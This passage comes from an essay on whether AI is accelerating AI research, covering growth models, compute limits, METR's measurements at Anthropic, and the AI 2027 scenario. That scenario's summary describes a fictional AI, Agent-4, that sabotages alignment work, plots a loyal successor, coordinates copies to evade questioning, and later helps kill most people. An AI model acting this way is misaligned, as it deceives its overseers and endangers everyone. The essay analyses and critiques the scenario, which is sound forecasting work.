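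The 90% intervals around those central estimates are wide. They run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three allow for progress that fades. The estimate of a year and a half also depends on an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. This is odd because λ is supposed to capture duplicated work, and Ord's account of the model limits it to 1 or less. The value of λ matters because r determines only whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how fast. Halving Chan and colleagues' averages for both λ and β leaves r unchanged, but reaching a tenfold pace then takes about 32 months instead of 17.

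Estimates of r based on historical data could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues point out that some gains credited to software may have depended on that growth, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low. No one has tested the equation on a workforce as large as full automation implies. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's chips alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems.

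### Whether computing power would hold it back

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips, and hiring more researchers doesn't produce more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If extra AI researchers mostly wait for the same chips, R will not rise in proportion to A, and the simple condition on r no longer applies.

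The answer depends heavily on how well thinking can replace experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that it can to some extent, and they lowered their estimate of r to account for fixed computing power. In a model like theirs that gave labour and computing power equal weight, 100 times as much labour would produce 10 times as much research effort, and adding labour would always help. In a more pessimistic model, the scarcer input sets the limit, so a million researchers with only enough chips for a thousand would achieve about as much as a thousand researchers.

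Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which model is closer to the truth, using changes in the relative price of labour and computing power. Chan and colleagues describe the result as depending on how large experiments have to be. The limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This works if small experiments remain informative as models grow. Suppose a company has enough compute for ten experiments, each a hundredth of the size of its biggest training run, and its algorithms then become twice as efficient. If experiments of the same size are still informative, it can now run twenty. But the company will also use the gain to train a model equivalent to one twice as large.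 If experiments have to grow in proportion, they must double in size too, and the company can still run only ten.

Much of the dispute is about how much researchers can learn about a large model from small experiments. They can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and millions of AI researchers might get better at it. But some methods are only clearly useful at scale. The gains from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are large with a lot of computing power but fairly small with a little.

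That creates a further problem, which Cunningham and colleagues take from work by Hans Gundlach and others. If most algorithmic progress helps only in very large training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips could discover excellent algorithms and be unable to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their supply of chips kept growing. With a fixed stock, researchers might look for algorithms that suit small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. This is plausible, but AI companies have had little reason to look for such algorithms.

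Some sceptics do expect an explosion, but a short one. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, doubted that it would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden, who report this view, expect several. At a tenfold yearly gain in effective compute, one order of magnitude is about a year of recent progress, so an explosion of that size would be a brief spurt, while one of several orders of magnitude could change the balance of power.

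Whitfill and Wu's findings were inconclusive, but better data could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff or twice the chips.

Training time is a separate constraint, since a large run can take three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model with further training or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much time either approach can save.

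### Whether the loop is strong enough now

The condition on r describes a company that has already automated all its research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating if companies added no more people or chips. They multiply three numbers, and the answer is yes if the product is above 1:

- The return to research, which is the same ratio λ/β as before. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year.
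- The gain in AI capability from better algorithms. On the Epoch Capabilities Index they put this at about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- The gain in research effort from one extra point on the index.

The second and third numbers replace the assumption that research effort rises in step with software. The third is the least certain. For the product to reach 1, each extra point would have to add about 15% (1/6.5) to research effort.

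Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, surveyed Anthropic staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The fourfold figure also describes people's own work, and labour is only one part of research.

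By this estimate, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be for the acceleration to sustain itself. It can still speed up progress, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic.

The result is sensitive to the first number. The same paper lists a newer estimate, by Ho, in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all sources of progress are counted. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the return to research would be about 2.1, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. But research inputs may also be growing faster than before, which would bring the return back down. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and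 extended acceleration. The paper also predicts that the gain per point will keep rising, and Chan and colleagues, who cite it, think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with a harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. METR's trial of AI agents on the contest to speed up model training fits this picture, because the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. A spurt could also end because AI improves only part of the process. If training a model has two stages of equal cost and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half, and further progress depends on the other stage.

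The software-only models leave out other feedback loops that would add to the acceleration. Better AI earns companies more money to buy more chips, and AI can also help design them. Research by Davidson and three economists, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off an intelligence explosion even if some tasks were hard to automate. These loops are slower because factories take years to build.

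### How large a lead becomes, and how much warning there is

The value of r determines whether a short lead produces a growing or shrinking advantage in software. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other. At r = 2, the leader's software starts out 1.25 times as good as its rival's. It is four times as good by month 11 and seven times as good two weeks later, although the rival is still only three months behind. At r = 0.8, the leader's advantage shrinks over the first year from about 1.5 times to 1.3 times.

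A government that believes in the first case has reason to fear a rival's lead of a few months, and Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. But a three-month lead is effectively smaller if the follower steals the model or has more chips. And if progress levels off, the follower reaches the same level three months later, so the leader gains a lasting advantage only by using those months to do something its rival can't undo.

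The amount of warning also depends on r. At r = 1.2, the pace of progress rises by only about a third in the first 11 months, which would be hard to distinguish from noise in the existing measures. It takes almost two years to double, compared with six months at r = 2. For any constant r above 1, the time left in the series is proportional to the current doubling time, so by the time observers see that progress has become twice as fast, half the time has already gone. The initial jump in Davidson and Houlden's model could leave even less time, since it comes as soon as the company deploys the system. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth will explode, because that depends on what happens later.

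Outsiders may also have little to measure in a software-only explosion, because companies use their newest systems internally first and the amount of hardware doesn't change. Eth and Davidson note that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or set thresholds for training compute, and that rapid software progress would soon make those measures outdated. They recommend following companies' research progress and testing their most powerful internal systems. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues lacked these figures when they tried to estimate the strength of the feedback loop.

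## Experiments and inside observation: is AI already speeding up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the feedback loop's strength depends on how much AI already helps researchers, a figure they based on asking staff. More direct evidence comes from METR's trials, which randomly allow or forbid AI use, from companies' counts of the work their models do, and from the eleven weeks METR spent with Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because AI improved and partly because the methods measure different things.

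### Trials with software developers

METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025. Sixteen developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years listed 246 real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most developers chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The same people worked with and without AI and could not choose which tasks allowed it, so neither skill nor choice of task should explain a difference in the average time tasks took.

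In METR's study, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward still believed it had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"). METR researcher Nate Rush told IBM that the study could not explain this gap. Quentin Anthony, one of the sixteen developers, suggested that people keep asking a model to solve a whole problem at once, even when it is unlikely to succeed, because they enjoy that more than the alternative.

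The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because the models were early ones and the developers knew their code so well that an assistant could help them less than it would help a newcomer. The misjudgement matters more now, since much of the evidence from inside AI companies is people's estimates of their own speed.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and its February 2026 progress report (METR, 2026) described data that suggested a speed-up, though its size was hard to estimate. By then some developers disliked working without AI so much that they stayed out of the study or held back the tasks they most wanted its help with. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI saves a quarter of her time. If she submits only the five that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will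 show no saving. This selection makes AI look less useful than it is, and the bias grows as AI improves.

### What the companies count

Companies have much more data than METR had in its trials, but no comparison group. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models started working alone for longer.

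Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Engineers who can get code with little effort will ask for more of it, including tools and tests they would not have bothered to write by hand. The Decoder notes that, at least in late 2025, the AI-written code was also somewhat worse than what people at Anthropic wrote.

Staff surveys show a similar rise. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that they could fully hand over up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mainly the tedious ones. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees how much Claude Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold. The company thought the true figure was a bit lower, citing METR's work on how developers overestimate their gains.

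METR was more critical of an earlier survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. In a review published that May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks from automated research. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing may have affected the answers. METR also thought that Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the criticism applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it did not cover Mythos Preview.

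In September 2026 Anthropic published a different kind of measure, its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the data to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027. But the index doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If the 26% were a share of working time, and handing it over took people no time, the remaining work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Most of a twofold speed-up would have to come from AI assisting with work that people still led. Claude also probably took over the easiest research first, in which case the next quarter of the research will be harder.

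OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can still be useful, but a success rate that includes assisted work doesn't account for the time people spend helping.

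Outsiders have also tested whether agents can do research without that direction. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and people who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please. Still, the pattern fits METR's finding that models could design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful. Because agents can do the coding without producing research that an expert would accept, the share of code they write is a poor guide to how much of the research they can do.

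### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They conducted about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, spending on AI agents, and the company's own analyses of how fast its algorithms were improving. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free for the work.

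METR did not expect to find much acceleration. It thought a marked speed-up would require a remarkable increase in some input other than compute, given diminishing returns to research and the industry's reliance on growing compute. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The main measurement in the public report uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against time and found that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate draws partly on three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic had given an earlier estimate of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher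 because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

That confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one version of the analysis. Other reasonable versions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation would make 1.9 doubtful as a measure of acceleration, while the second would give us a reason to distrust the rivals' scores.

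Based on this and everything else it had seen, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, though they disagreed on many points and were less certain about broader tasks.

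METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Rodriguez said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long (*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, where "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself).

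This figure comes from judgement, so we should not treat it like the slope of the index. There is no matching company that did the same research without AI to compare against. METR could rule out some rival explanations and check that the timing and the interviews fitted what remained. This approach is sensible, but it can miss a cause nobody thought of, or several modest causes that together made a large difference.

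METR also looked for bottlenecks that might soon stop the acceleration. It found no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. This finding is directly relevant to the dispute over whether AI researchers would run out of chips for their experiments. But METR changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as it got more details, and it is not confident in its final assessment.

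Readers cannot check that assessment because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other evidence. METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that material had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster.

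Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. The redacted material may therefore contain better evidence for a doubling, but it evidently did not settle the matter for the people who read it. Outsiders have METR's considered judgement, and METR has no financial stake in the answer.

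### Why twelvefold, twofold and 1.7-fold can all be right

Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The 12-fold figure is consistent with progress only doubling in speed, because the two figures measure different things.

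| Figure | What it compares | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | A worker's output with AI and without it | Staff estimates |
| 1.9 times | Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 and before | Benchmark scores |
| About 1.7 times | The current pace of progress and the pace without AI's added help | Arithmetic from METR's judgements |

METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals need not speed up the whole company. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and people spend five of them working and five waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, their five weeks of work shrink to about three days, but the experiments still take five weeks, so the project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast.

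Some of the extra output is also less valuable. A researcher might have AI build six versions of a tool because it takes her almost no effort, and honestly report that building them by hand would have taken weeks. But without AI she would have built only one, so her estimate greatly overstates how much the project gained.

The calculation for the last row sets the old pace at 1 and the current pace at 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the other causes alone would have raised the pace to only 1.2. Progress is therefore 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would be without the AI help added since the earlier period. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace gives a speedup from AI of about 1.2 to 2.1 times. The figure Anthropic gave with Haiku 5.5 is also 1.7, but the match is a coincidence because that figure measured growth in the index from all causes.

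Confusing these quantities can lead to large errors. A forecaster who used 12 in a model of research progress would expect years of improvement within months. One who used 2 would credit AI with Anthropic's other improvements after October 2025. Even the correct figure describes only how much AI helps now. Whether progress keeps accelerating by itself depends on the returns to research, r, which METR's report does not estimate.

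### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between total and AI-attributable acceleration mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to Rodriguez, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading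 indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). KSL reported that METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

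In September Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, when it released Claude Opus 5.5 that month, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. These findings conflict less with METR's report than the headlines suggested. METR's twofold figure includes all causes, and AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. METR also had data from models that finished training in September and October. And because it thought other causes were important in late 2025, the index could have risen at double speed for a year without AI alone doubling the pace for nearly that long. But the uncertainty range includes two, so "not yet" sounds more reassuring than the evidence allowed. Cotra, commenting as a reader on her METR colleagues' report, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

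Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's publication. On 10 November, it said in an amended prospectus for its planned stock market flotation that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had said in the system card (a safety and performance report) for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model while the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading.

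The declaration therefore supports METR's findings less than it first appears to. Anthropic decided that a doubling was close enough to act as though it had arrived, but did not announce that it had measured a doubling due to AI. This is a reasonable way to use an early-warning threshold when measurements lag behind events. McCandlish had also promised that Anthropic would do its own analysis of progress.

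### How much one company's index can establish

AECI gives good evidence that the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen faster since October 2025. Nobody outside the company could have seen this as clearly, because the models with the fastest gains are not publicly available. The index is less informative about work that a computer cannot easily grade. METR warns that the index may exaggerate general AI progress because it concentrates on verifiable tasks, but also says that it has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

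The result also depends on the earlier period, because METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace were a third higher than METR's baseline, the same recent progress would be a 1.4-fold acceleration instead of a 1.9-fold one. Anthropic might then have been catching up for part of the time rather than progressing faster than AI companies usually can.

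A steeper line doesn't show what made it steeper, either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves on four measures of AI capability by checking how well each curve predicted held-back data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four and attributed it to reasoning models, which people could have developed without help from AI. The arrival of those models can't by itself explain Anthropic's change of pace, since OpenAI released o1 well before October 2025. But companies kept scaling up the same kind of training afterwards, and a benchmark index would rise whether people or AI had found the improvements.

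Anthropic's 1.9 is also not a reliable guide to the rest of the industry. OpenAI may be further ahead or further behind in automating its research, and the estimate for all developers combined is lower. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models after pretraining had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If companies used the same text, outsiders could compare their progress without relying on a choice of benchmarks. The comparison would still leave out gains from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining, and outsiders would need evidence from inside the companies to work out how much of the progress was due to AI.

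## Scenario forecasts: AI 2027 and how it has fared

Time horizons, growth equations and METR's data from Anthropic all concern how fast AI improves, not how a president or a rival company would respond. A scenario forecast is meant to cover both in one dated story, so its writers have to decide what happens month by month. The best-known example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Eli Lifland (a highly ranked competitive forecaster), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style.

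### How the authors built it

Kokotajlo and colleagues started from trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They wrote the story up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over, by their account many times. The first ending they finished depicted a disaster, so they wrote a second, more hopeful one that branches off late in the story. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

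In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario covering 2022 to 2026. According to AI 2027, it got many things wrong but correctly predicted step-by-step reasoning in language models, sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. That is a good record for one scenario, though none of these correct predictions was about AI speeding up its own development.

Each month in AI 2027 builds on the one before, so the later parts are much less certain than the earlier ones. AI 2027 describes its forecast through 2026 as far better grounded than the rest. It compares predicting the last part, where AI is more capable than the best humans in most fields, to guessing the moves of a much stronger chess player.

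### The story

AI 2027 describes the AI agents of mid-2025 as impressive but unreliable. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on models that can help with AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. China's leaders respond by centralizing the country's AI research around one company, DeepCent, which has much less computing power than OpenBrain.

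In January 2027, OpenBrain's new model, Agent-2, triples the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain keeps it from the public, but in February Chinese spies steal its weights. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and tries to sabotage DeepCent with cyberattacks, which do little damage. By March, Agent-3 can write code better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, yet algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, partly because experiments still need chips. By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as they would without AI.

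Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks and the appearance of honesty, which OpenBrain could not reliably tell from real honesty. It develops the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if it had been holding back on purpose. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press. The government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

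In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins officials' trust by being extremely useful, and both countries give AI control of more and more of their armed forces and industry. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that is really a bargain between the two AIs. Their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

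In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside experts and cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. The copies contradict one another when questioned separately, and OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a weaker model that reasons in plain English that people can read. The US government makes the trailing American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50% and makes up for the delay. In July 2028 the United States and China reach a deal, and humans stay in control.

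### 2027 as the most likely year

When AI 2027 was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median was 2030 for the superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding job at an AI company better, faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineer. A forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than her median. For example, she might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 and 2029 15% each, and spread the other 50% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is then 2027 and her median is the end of 2029, though she thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027.

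Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. The team also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly go about five times faster or slower than in the scenario.

In January 2026 several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues objected that the articles exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. The year in the title *AI 2027* made the two easy to confuse, and Kokotajlo and colleagues conceded that they had not reported their old medians very prominently.

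### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise is a game in which people play the main actors in a crisis and decide what each would do. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes one that takes four hours and 8 to 14 people. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it.

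The project reports that it has run the game more than 30 times, and most runs end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen every time, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a third world war. Sometimes the governments barely react and the leading company ends up with the power.

These results provide little evidence about how likely any of this is. The players can't decide whether China steals the model or whether anyone builds a superhuman coder, because both have already happened when the game starts. A congressional staffer playing the president doesn't have to answer to voters, manage generals or risk a career, and a journalist playing China's leader may mostly reveal what American journalists expect of China. Superintelligence often arrives in the games, but that also depends on how fast the organisers let the technology advance. And since the exercises helped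 to shape the scenario, any resemblance between the two isn't independent support.

They are more useful for finding moves that nobody had considered. If a player can defeat a treaty plan within an hour by hiding a data centre, the plan probably needs work, regardless of what real governments would do.

For comparison, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues described how a separate game, Intelligence Rising, tended to play out, drawing on the experience of the people who ran it. Players usually formed blocs along national lines, with American technology companies siding with the United States and Chinese ones with China. Governments reacted late. Cooperation was hard and usually came only when a government imposed it, for instance by nationalising companies. Even after players agreed to slow down, they had trouble trusting one another. Taiwan often came up but did not usually decide the outcome.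 Two games with different designers produced similar trouble over cooperation, which gives the finding a little support. But both groups of designers were already worried about AI races, and facilitators may remember the dramatic sessions best.

### The timeline model

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of the scenario. Titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, went through the roughly 300 lines of code behind the forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. One version of that forecast extrapolates the growth of METR's time horizon until it is long enough for AI to take over coding.

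Much of the critique concerns a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings (a thousandfold increase) take 26 months, twenty (a millionfold increase) take 35, and infinitely many take only 40. If every doubling took four months, ten would take 40 months and twenty would take 80. So on the superexponential curve, a superhuman coder arrives only nine months later if it needs a horizon a million times longer than today's rather than a thousand times longer. The forecast date depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve, which a few years of data can't establish.

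Some acceleration is reasonable to expect, because METR's estimated doubling time had already dropped from seven months to about four, and because an AI that could do everything people can would have no finite time horizon. But neither reason is enough to work out how quickly the doublings should shorten. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, describes an earlier test of the same code in which the chance of superexponential growth was set to about zero because the curve looked suspicious.

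Lifland had released an improved model shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. In July 2025 the AI Futures Project moved the model's median a year and a half later, while keeping 2027 as a serious possibility. Lifland argued that the model was still the least bad one available and that publishing it let other people find its faults, as titotal had done. Some readers answered that a bad model can be worse than none, citing Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of the critique but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

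The critique undermines the model's claim to precision, but it doesn't show, and wasn't meant to show, that AGI in 2027 was impossible. Another forecaster who extrapolated METR's data got a median of 2030 and gave AGI in 2027 less than a 10% chance. A planner who accepted those estimates would still have had to take 2027 seriously as an unlikely possibility.

### Fiction, detail and the race

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about language models, dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction, although the project lists him as a reviewer. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) was kinder, calling it "rigorously researched science fiction". That label is fair for much of the text, which includes details nobody has evidence for, such as a 6–4 vote. But unlike ordinary fiction, *AI 2027* also makes predictions in its footnotes that could turn out wrong,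 such as a particular score on a coding test by mid-2025. Confusingly, it uses the same confident present tense for both.

Vivid detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is, even though every added detail makes it less likely. In the scenario, AI automates coding by early 2027, research then speeds up enormously, China steals a leading model, the best AI is misaligned, its makers notice, and they carry on anyway. If each of these six steps had a 70% chance given the ones before, all six would have about a 12% chance of happening, which is probably lower than most readers would guess.

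The authors reply that vague forecasts are more likely to be true but less useful. Lifland said on AXRP that working through a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely. The scenario's exact sequence of events is improbable, but losing control of AI doesn't depend on every step. For example, a misaligned Agent-4 would be dangerous even if no spy had stolen Agent-2.

Readers would be less likely to mistake a scenario for a prediction if they saw several side by side. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for good alternatives to *AI 2027*. The Centre for Future Generations developed its own set of scenarios using a systematic procedure, then refined the drafts with outside experts. It also consulted the *AI 2027* team. None of these alternatives became nearly as well known as *AI 2027*, so many people have only that story in mind.

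Another worry is that a story about a race encourages people to race. An official who reads that China steals a model and is two months behind may decide to go faster. The authors say that the scenario is not a recommendation and that they prefer the choice to slow down, and nearly everyone dies in the race ending. But a hawkish reader could still conclude from the slowdown ending that the way to win is to race a little more carefully. In that ending, the United States and China consider an agreement in December 2027 but don't reach one until mid-2028, after America has put most of its computing power into one project and pulled ahead.

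Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). It is hard to establish whether the scenario made him or anyone else more inclined to race. The scenario's authors have since published *AI 2040*, which recommends that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown.

### Grading the 2025 predictions

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each quantitative prediction they estimated a multiplier, which is 1 if progress matched the scenario and 0.5 if it was half as fast. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, the best score was 72% when they made the forecast, and they expected 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The simplest calculation, 2.5 divided by 13, gives a multiplier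 of about 0.2.

Other predictions did better:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
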